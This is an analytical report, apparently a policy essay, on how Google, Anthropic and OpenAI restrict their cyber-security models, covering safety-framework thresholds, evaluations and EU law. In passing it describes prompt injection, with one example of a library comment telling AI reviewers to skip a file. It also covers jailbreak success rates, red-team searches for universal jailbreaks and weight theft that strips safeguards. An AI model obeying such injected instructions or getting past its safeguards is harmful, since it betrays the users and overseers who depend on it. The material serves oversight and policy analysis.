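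The restriction also relies on the public model's refusals, because the two models share a core. In the model card for 3.8 Flash, Google DeepMind lists resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) among the limitations it is still working on. Someone who jailbroke the public model might get whatever part of Flash Cyber's skill is in the shared core, without applying to the Fairwind Program.

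One published safety result seems to cover both models. Google reports that the 3.8 models are much better at resisting prompt injection, as measured by Gray Swan, an AI security company. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a comment in an open-source library telling any AI reviewer to skip a certain file. Resistance to this is valuable in a tool that scans other people's code.

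### The framework's cyber level

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets capability levels at which a model needs extra protection. At a critical capability level, a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures". Version 3.1, published in April, added tracked capability levels for less serious, "significant" harm. These cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and a model's ability to evade human control, but not cyber attacks.

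The framework's only cyber level is a critical one, called Cyber uplift level 1. A model reaches it if it provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe ...". Uplift here means help beyond what an attacker would have without generative AI. The framework also has alert thresholds, which signal that a model may reach a critical level before its next full assessment.

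| Threshold | Exists for cyber? | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Alert threshold | Yes | A closer analysis of the risk and a response plan |
| Tracked level | No | Safeguards and a risk review in proportion to the lower harm |
| Critical level | Yes | A safety case, internal approval before outside release, and stronger security for the model's weights |

Someone who stole a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, could remove its safeguards. At the critical cyber level, Google DeepMind recommends security strong enough to deal with insiders and well-resourced groups outside government. It accepts that states might also want such a model but considers still higher security not worth the harm to innovation, partly because automated defences could limit the damage from a theft.

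Google can still release a model that reaches the critical level if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. It may consider how few people will have access and whether rivals' public models offer similar skill with weaker safeguards. Under this framework, Google could therefore have released Flash Cyber to selected partners even if the model had reached the critical level.

These decisions rest mostly on Google's own judgement. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a member of the research group GovAI, welcomes the tracked levels but criticises the framework for giving outsiders a limited role. It also points out that the framework doesn't specify who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

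### How Google has tested for it

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company tested an earlier model against the same cyber level. The company's researchers studied more than ten of the most damaging cyber attacks of the past 15 years. Experts estimated what each stage of an attack had cost, and the researchers estimated how much of that stage might be automated by AI. The researchers then used hacking challenges to gauge how much cheaper the model could make such attacks.

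Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges that each tested a single skill, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. It passed the alert threshold, which Gemini 2.5 Pro had been the first to reach. Google DeepMind also tested the model on 13 newer challenges that simulate a whole multi-stage attack. It completed none of them, and Google DeepMind concluded that it was below the critical level.

The researchers gave the model between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted it as solved if one attempt succeeded. This is a cautious way to look for danger. With 200 independent attempts, a model that succeeds 1% of the time has about an 87% chance of solving a challenge. The test is much weaker with ten attempts, since a model that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 60% chance of failing all ten. The report doesn't specify how many attempts the model had at each of the 13 simulated attacks,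 and it calls those results preliminary.

### From 3.5 Flash to 3.8 Flash

Google DeepMind doesn't repeat the full assessment for every model. Its model cards *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) and *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) compare those models with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the company had fully assessed. It then fully assessed 3.7 Flash and compared 3.8 Flash with 3.7 Flash.

| Model | Basis for the judgement | Result for cyber |
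|---|---|---|
| 3.5 Flash (May) | Comparison with 3.1 Pro and additional cyber tests | Below the critical level |
| 3.6 Flash (July) | Comparison with 3.1 Pro and additional cyber tests | Below the critical level |
| 3.7 Flash (August) | Full assessment | Alert threshold reached, critical level not reached |
| 3.8 Flash (September) | Comparison with 3.7 Flash | Unlikely to reach the critical level |

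Google DeepMind's judgement on 3.8 Flash depends on its assessment of 3.7 Flash. It found no "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" for 3.8 Flash in the domains its safety framework covers, and inferred that this model too was unlikely to reach any tracked or critical level. The 3.7 card gives the cyber result in a single line, without scores, and links to a separate framework report.

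Comparing a new model with one already tested is a reasonable way to save work, especially when the two are three weeks apart. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, suggests a similar method. Google's framework also requires that the new model be compared with the last fully assessed one, so that a series of small gains can't go unnoticed.

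Google DeepMind reported running additional cyber tests on 3.5 and 3.6 Flash because earlier Gemini 3 models had reached the alert threshold. The 3.8 model card mentions no such tests, even though 3.8 Flash's immediate predecessor had also reached the threshold. Google may have run some without reporting them, and the framework makes them optional. Still, when a model is already past the alert threshold, a new test is much stronger evidence than an inference from the previous test.

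### Does the assessment cover Flash Cyber?

Flash Cyber has fewer safeguards than the general model and, according to Google, more skill at security work. Only the difference in skill should affect the capability assessment, because the framework defines its critical levels as if a model had no safeguards. Having fewer safeguards still increases the risk in practice, since a partner who wanted to misuse Flash Cyber would meet fewer refusals.

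Google DeepMind compared 3.8 Flash with 3.7 Flash, so its conclusion applies to Flash Cyber only if the Cyber version adds nothing important to the general model's offensive ability. Google's July results make that doubtful, because the specialised 3.5 model that Popa and Flynn described was better than its general counterpart at finding flaws and produced a working exploit.

The card's "no material increase" and the cyber gains Google announced on the same day can both be true because they describe different models. The card compares two general models, while the announced gains were Flash Cyber's improvements over older models and rivals.

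The two statements also concern different abilities. Google's benchmarks measured how well Flash Cyber finds and repairs flaws, whereas the framework covers how much a model helps with a major attack, which involves many other steps. Suppose an attack costs $1 million, including $200,000 to find a usable flaw. A model that halved the cost of finding the flaw would cut the total by only 10%, and one that eliminated that cost would cut the total by 20%. This calculation understates the danger from attackers who couldn't have found the flaw without the model, however much they spent.

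An earlier model card shows that general coding skill can rise sharply without a matching rise on the framework's measure. On the programming benchmark DeepSWE, 3.6 Flash scored 49% and 3.1 Pro scored 12%. Google DeepMind still found no material increase in the framework's domains, and its additional cyber tests supported that conclusion. For 3.8 Flash, it published the same conclusion without such tests, even though Google credits security training with part of the improvement in the shared core. The conclusion is plausible for the general model, but we can infer little from it about Flash Cyber.

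Flash Cyber's skills are more directly relevant under other companies' definitions. The Frontier Model Forum notes that nearly every developer treats the discovery of zero-day exploits as a major marker of danger. Amazon's threshold, for example, is help that would let a moderately skilled person discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. Because Google's expert researchers were using the model, the July exploit doesn't show that Flash Cyber would cross that threshold, but it is a reason for Google to test the Cyber version separately.

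Google does not seem to have published a model card or safety report for either Flash Cyber model, though it may have shared one privately. Tabbit's *Google DeepMind Gemini 3.7 Flash Model Card* (2026) reproduces a list of Google DeepMind's latest model cards. The list includes 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite but not 3.5 Flash Cyber, which Google launched alongside them in July.

The framework allows Google to skip an assessment for low-risk releases, such as giving a model to "a small number of trusted testers", if the remaining risk is acceptable. The July pilot might have qualified, but the September release has a much larger pool of partners and qualifies only if few of them can use Flash Cyber.

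Google's decision to restrict the model doesn't show whether it reached the critical level. The framework allows Google to release a model without further safeguards if it hasn't reached any level, but Google may choose to be more careful. It could have restricted Flash Cyber out of ordinary caution about a dual-use tool, or out of concern that the model was close to the level.

On its frontier safety page, Google DeepMind says that its safety reports contain the full results of its evaluations. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published a month after Flash Cyber's release, has chapters on the cyber level, independent testing, resistance to jailbreaks and the Fairwind Program. A much shorter document would be enough for Flash Cyber. The most useful figure would be how many simulated attacks the model completes with its safeguards switched off, which Google could publish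 without revealing how to carry out any of them.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

European law may require more documentation than Google has published. According to The Next Web, Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires the developer of any general-purpose model placed on the EU market to prepare technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

Developers of models that pose a "systemic risk" have further duties. The law presumes such a risk when training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic calculations with decimal numbers. Ten thousand chips, each doing 10¹⁵ of these a second, would take about 12 days to reach this threshold. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission of such a model within two weeks. The Next Web reported that Google had not disclosed whether any of its recent Flash models crossed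 the threshold.

It is unclear how these rules apply to Flash Cyber. Google hasn't named the governments in the programme, so outsiders can't tell whether any are in the EU. Restricted access alone seems unlikely to exempt Google if some customers are in the EU, because supplying a model only to selected customers is still supplying it.

Google could also argue that Flash Cyber is too specialised to count as general-purpose, though that would be difficult because it shares its core with 3.8 Flash. One set of documents might cover both models if Flash Cyber counts as a version of 3.8 Flash. If it counts as a separate model, Google might have to publish a summary of its training data, which would be the first official public account of the security material.

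The compute threshold raises a similar problem, because Google built 3.8 Flash on a series of earlier models. Suppose the original model took 8 × 10²⁴ operations and each of four updates took another 6 × 10²³. No single step would exceed the threshold, but the total of 1.04 × 10²⁵ would. The extra training for Flash Cyber would probably be well below the threshold on its own, but it could push the total over if the earlier training also counted.

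Google also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. According to the GovAI post, Anthropic and OpenAI have written separate safety frameworks to meet European and Californian rules, while Google DeepMind appears to rely on its existing one. If so, the missing assessment of Flash Cyber could matter to regulators as well as to customers. Google may have given unpublished documents to the European Commission.

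## How later and rival cyber models were released

Eight weeks after the September launch, Google restricted access again, this time to its most capable general model. Anthropic and OpenAI also limit who can use their strongest security models. All three companies vet users themselves, but they differ in whom they admit, what the restricted model does that the public one doesn't, and how long the limits last.

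### Gemini 4 Carbon: 13 days of restricted access

Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October 2026. Carbon is a general model built on Gemini 4 Argon, which Google had opened to the public two weeks earlier. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* that Google gave Carbon first to a subset of cyber defenders and planned to add more Fairwind partners gradually. Google planned to use their feedback to refine the safeguards before giving access to developers, businesses and consumers, but it set no date for that wider release.

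Google released Carbon more widely on 10 November. According to 日本時事新聞's *グーグル、最上位AI「Gemini 4 Carbon」一般提供* (2026), a Japanese news report, the company opened it to paying developers and businesses, to researchers, and to subscribers to its most expensive consumer plan. Businesses could also use it in CodeMender.

The head start probably helped more with finding flaws than with repairing them. Argon was already public and scored only three points below Carbon on CWE-Bench, so outsiders had a repair tool that was nearly as good. On open-source code, however, Google measured Carbon's recall as just over 25% higher than Argon's, meaning that if Argon found 60 of 100 known flaws, Carbon would find about 75.

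日本時事新聞 also gives results from an internal Google system that finds, sorts and repairs flaws automatically. With Carbon, the system found every flaw in the test and sorted 95% of its findings correctly. It could still miss flaws in a real program, where the total number is unknown. The 95% is closer to a false-alarm figure than anything Google published for Flash Cyber, but the errors may include both keeping false findings and discarding real flaws, which is usually much worse.

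In September, Google's Chrome team said Flash Cyber produced 2.6 times as many correct patches as the best commercial models. In October, the team reported that Carbon was more than ten times better at producing high-quality fixes than another lab's large model. Constantin notes that Google didn't name that lab, and it hadn't named the rivals in September either, so the two ratios can't show how much Google improved between the releases.

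Carbon also scored 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro, which tests whether a model can find real vulnerabilities, and 54.8% on ExploitGym, which tests whether it can determine that a flaw is exploitable. Cornelißen points out that Google ran these tests without the safeguards it adds to the product. The scores therefore reflect the restricted cyber version better than the public one, which may refuse some of the tasks.

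Kovacs (2026), in *Google Widens Gemini 4 Carbon Access After AI Agents Verify Signal Code*, reported that Google's engineers had also used agents built on Carbon to prove security guarantees for libsignal, the code library behind the Signal messaging app. Unlike a search for flaws, which can always miss one, a proof rules out every violation of the property it covers, but it doesn't protect against flaws outside that property.

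### What the 13 days could achieve

Thirteen days gave partners very little time for repairs. At two patches every working day, the hypothetical hospital network would have fixed only 18 of its 60 flaws by 10 November, even if Google had given it access on the first day. Partners who joined later, as Google widened access, had less time.

A real case took much longer. Cornelißen reports that Wiz, the security company Google owns, used Argon to find the PHP2Shell flaws on 19 August. PHP is a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. Its developers shipped emergency fixes on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). That was 63 days after the discovery and eight days after Google released Argon publicly.

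The public version of Argon has safeguards, so an attacker couldn't simply have asked it to repeat Wiz's search. But for those eight days, protection depended on the safeguards rather than on restricted access. Had a partner found similar flaws with Carbon on 28 October and the repair taken equally long, the fix would have arrived on 30 December, seven weeks after the public release. A head start of a few weeks suits an organisation that finds flaws in its own website and can fix them the same evening, but it is much less suitable for shared software, because many people have to coordinate the repair and every user then has to install it.

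The PHP case also shows that Google itself may get the longest head start. Wiz had Argon in August, before outside partners could apply to Fairwind. This gives Google's security business an advantage over competitors, though not necessarily an unfair one, since Wiz used the time to find flaws in software that others depend on.

The other purpose of the 13 days was to improve the safeguards. Google published these results for the public version of Carbon:

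| Safeguard test | Argon | Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts by an attacking AI that got through in a simulated environment | 3.1% | 0.8% |
| Automated cyber attack requests that got through in Gray Swan's test | 9.86% | 2.17% |

Both failure rates fell by about three quarters, but a persistent attacker can still make many attempts. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 22 tries to have an even chance of getting past Argon's safeguards and about 87 to have the same chance with Carbon's. In practice, similar attempts tend to fail together, and someone who sends dozens of obviously harmful requests may lose their account before one succeeds. Google's figures don't cover either effect.

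Google also hired Trajectory Labs to look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards on a wide range of questions. The testers spent 132 hours and sent more than 13,000 requests without finding a new one. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because a thousand members of the public spending ten minutes each would put in more hours, and an attacker may need only a jailbreak that works for one kind of request.

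These results don't show how much the restricted period contributed to the improvement, because Google compared the public Carbon with Argon rather than with the version it gave defenders on 28 October. The improvement might have come from the partners' feedback, or Google might have had most of it ready before the announcement.

### Carbon for Cyber, and what became of Flash Cyber

Google kept one version, Gemini 4 Carbon for Cyber, restricted after 10 November. It has stronger defensive functions than the public model, and organisations still have to pass Fairwind's vetting to get it. The public model's prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens were due to double after 30 November. Those prices don't apply to the restricted version, and Google hasn't specified a price for it, just as it didn't for Flash Cyber.

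Google is also recruiting users country by country. Telecompaper describes the early access for Japanese government agencies, financial institutions and infrastructure operators as part of a broader initiative to strengthen the country's cybersecurity. Participants get both Carbon for Cyber and its harness, CodeMender, probably through Fairwind, which Google uses to distribute the model elsewhere. Organisations in countries without such an initiative can also apply, but they may have a harder time. When Carbon opened to the public, Newzroom dot Africa's *Google makes Gemini 4 Carbon available to developers and enterprises* (2026) noted that African organisations would want to know where Google hosted the model, how quickly it responded and what safeguards it had.

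By late November, Google DeepMind's description of the Fairwind Program referred to "Gemini for cyber models" and no longer named Flash Cyber. Flash Cyber seems to have remained in use, at least in CodeMender. The plural "models" suggests an umbrella name, and Google Cloud's documentation still lists Flash Cyber as CodeMender's fallback when the public Argon or Carbon refuses a task.

Flash Cyber may also remain in use because of its price. At the public prices from 1 December, reading ten million tokens of code costs $40 with Carbon and $7.50 with the general 3.8 Flash. If the cyber versions have similar prices, a partner could scan its code five times with Flash Cyber for less than one scan with Carbon for Cyber. Carbon for Cyber, the stronger model, is probably the better choice for a difficult flaw, and Flash Cyber for checking every small change to a program. Google could still withdraw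 Flash Cyber soon. It removed 3.6 Flash from CodeMender four months after release, and on the same schedule it would remove Flash Cyber in early January.

Cornelißen reports that Google offers Fairwind partners zero data retention when they use the model directly, outside CodeMender. This further weakens Google's supervision, because Google would have no stored prompts to examine if it suspected a partner of misuse. Automated filters could still block a harmful request as it arrived.

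### Claude Mythos: one model under two names

In June, Anthropic released the same model as Claude Fable 5 for the public and as Claude Mythos 5, with looser safeguards, for restricted access. Cornelißen writes that Anthropic limited Mythos to partners in a scheme called Project Glasswing.

Anthropic repeated the arrangement on 9 November with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos, and Anthropic decides whether to admit them.

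Mythos is broader than Flash Cyber because it includes biomedical research. A laboratory developing a vaccine may ask how a virus infects cells, but so might someone planning to cause an outbreak. Safeguards that block the person planning an outbreak can also block the laboratory, just as cyber safeguards can block the clinic's developer. Google loosened only the cyber safeguards on Flash Cyber. Ideally, Anthropic would also loosen only the safeguards that block each applicant's work, since a vaccine laboratory has no reason to write exploits.

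Mythos and Fable share an underlying model, so any improvement to it reaches both. Mythos therefore can't fall behind Fable the way 3.5 Flash Cyber fell behind Google's general models within weeks.

It would also make the effect of the safeguards easier to measure. If Mythos solved 80 of 100 security tasks and Fable solved 50 in the same harness, the safeguards would very probably explain the difference. A similar gap between Flash Cyber and 3.8 Flash could come from the safeguards, extra security training or both.

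The disadvantage is that anyone who completely bypassed Fable's safeguards would have the full abilities of Mythos, the restricted model, without applying for access. A jailbreak of 3.8 Flash would expose only the part of Flash Cyber's skill that comes from the core the two models share.

Mythos 5.2 came out on the same day as Fable 5.2, so unlike Carbon, it gave defenders no head start over the public. Approved organisations instead got permission to do work that Fable blocks. That permission has no fixed end date, and Anthropic was still restricting Mythos five months after Mythos 5 came out.

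### OpenAI's levels of trust

OpenAI offers its specialised security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to defenders under a scheme called Trusted Access. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also places the Fairwind Program under "Trusted Access", in its chapter on safety measures.

The two schemes treat small users very differently. OpenAI's cybersecurity action plan describes a range of access, from ordinary users who want to make their own code safer to organisations that can protect many others. The level depends on trust, need and how much good the user could do as a defender. OpenAI's principle is that users of stronger or less restricted models should face stricter checks, closer monitoring and tighter conditions on what they use them for, and should make firmer promises about security.

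In a hypothetical version of this scheme, a student might confirm her identity and get help finding flaws in a small app she wrote. A consultant who tests clients' websites might also have to show that the clients had agreed. A national cyber agency could get the most permissive model, under close monitoring and a formal contract. All three would have some route to better tools, while Fairwind would admit only the agency and possibly the consultant's employer.

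GPT-5.5-Cyber presumably belongs near the strict end of the range, because a model specialised for security work is both powerful and permissive. The ordinary user OpenAI describes may therefore get a general model with fewer refusals rather than the Cyber model. That would still help the lone maintainer who can't use Fairwind, especially when CodeMender has to exploit a suspected flaw to confirm it.

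OpenAI and Google also differ on monitoring. OpenAI says it monitors more as a model becomes more permissive, while Google offers its vetted partners zero data retention on its least restricted models. Google relies more on checking the organisation beforehand, which works well if partners stay honest and their accounts stay secure. OpenAI's approach is more likely to catch a partner that later becomes dishonest, but customers with sensitive code may not want OpenAI to see it.

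OpenAI may not have replaced GPT-5.5-Cyber with a newer specialised model. The OpenAI models in Google's later CWE-Bench comparisons were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, neither of which is labelled Cyber. OpenAI may have a successor without published scores, or it may have decided, as Anthropic did, that different safeguards on a general model are enough.

### The releases compared

| Restricted release | Who could get it | Who vets them | Difference from the public model | Length of restriction |
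|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, 2 September | Governments, infrastructure operators, software maintainers and other partners | Google | Security tuning and looser cyber safeguards | No announced end |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, 28 October | Selected cyber defenders, then more Fairwind partners | Google | No public version existed yet | 13 days |
| Gemini 4 Carbon for Cyber | Fairwind partners, with an early-access offer in Japan | Google | Stronger defensive functions | Continued after Carbon's public release |
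| Claude Mythos 5.2, 9 November | Approved cybersecurity and biomedical organisations | Anthropic | Same underlying model, looser safeguards | No announced end |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Defenders in Trusted Access, at a level that depends on trust and need | OpenAI | Specialised for security work | Tied to the user's level of trust |

### Restricting a variant or the first weeks

Flash Cyber's release was more like that of Mythos 5.2 than that of Google's own Carbon. For Flash Cyber and Mythos 5.2, each company released a public model and, on the same day, a more permissive version for approved users only. Google at first withheld Carbon from the public entirely, then opened it to everyone.

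The two methods protect against different dangers. A long enough delay gives defenders time to fix their software before attackers can misuse the model. But the delay offers no protection after it ends, and until then it keeps the model from people with no interest in security, such as biologists and accountants. Google seems to have recognised this last drawback, since it promised wider access "as soon as possible".

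A restricted variant lets these users have the general model immediately, while security teams keep their advantage for as long as the general model refuses the kind of work they do. That advantage depends entirely on the general model's safeguards, which attackers can test from the day of release. A company that isn't confident in those safeguards would do better to delay the general model as well.

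Google gave partners early access to Carbon and kept the cyber version restricted, which seems the most sensible of these approaches. The delay before the public release gave Google some time to improve the safeguards, but its length was the weak point. Google could have tied the public release to a result, such as partners fixing most of the serious flaws they had found, though it would then have had to persuade businesses to wait while Anthropic and OpenAI released rival models.

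### Vetting organisations or individuals

Google and Anthropic admit organisations to their restricted models, while OpenAI's scheme also admits individuals. Organisations are easier to hold to their promises because they have reputations and contracts to lose, can discipline employees who misuse the model, and usually control the software they want to fix. However, the AI company never really checks the people within the organisation who use the model.

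Checking individuals links access to a known person, who keeps the same record after changing jobs. It also lets people who maintain important software on their own get access. However, an identity check doesn't show what someone intends, so a criminal with a genuine passport could pass it, as could someone using an account stolen from a verified user.

Releasing a model to more people also leads to more misuse if the rate of misuse stays the same. If all 650 of Google's partners gave the model to five employees each, and one user in a thousand misused it, there would be about three misusers among 3,250 users. At the same rate, there would be 100 among 100,000 verified individuals. Those individuals might also repair thousands of programs that no large organisation looks after, so the additional misuse isn't a sufficient reason to exclude them, but it is a good reason to give them less permissive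 models, as OpenAI's principle implies.

### The role of governments

Governments take part in these schemes mostly as customers. Flynn put them first when he introduced Fairwind, Google offered Japan's agencies early access to Carbon for Cyber, and OpenAI planned to extend Trusted Access to government defenders "at every level", including state and local ones. Including local governments could matter a good deal, because a town's IT department is unlikely to attract Google's attention the way a national authority does.

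Cornelißen reports that Google took part in a voluntary US government programme for testing new models before release, and that Google mentioned this when it explained Carbon's cautious rollout. Google hasn't published what the testers found or whether they asked for changes, so it is unclear whether the testing affected the 13-day delay.

Testing a model is also different from deciding who may use it. Google reviews Fairwind applications itself, and its published rules don't give any government a say. A government might know that an applicant is under investigation or secretly controlled by a foreign agency, even when Google's background check shows nothing wrong. A veto would let governments act on that knowledge, but it would also let them exclude a company for political reasons or keep a rival state's hospitals from repairing their software.
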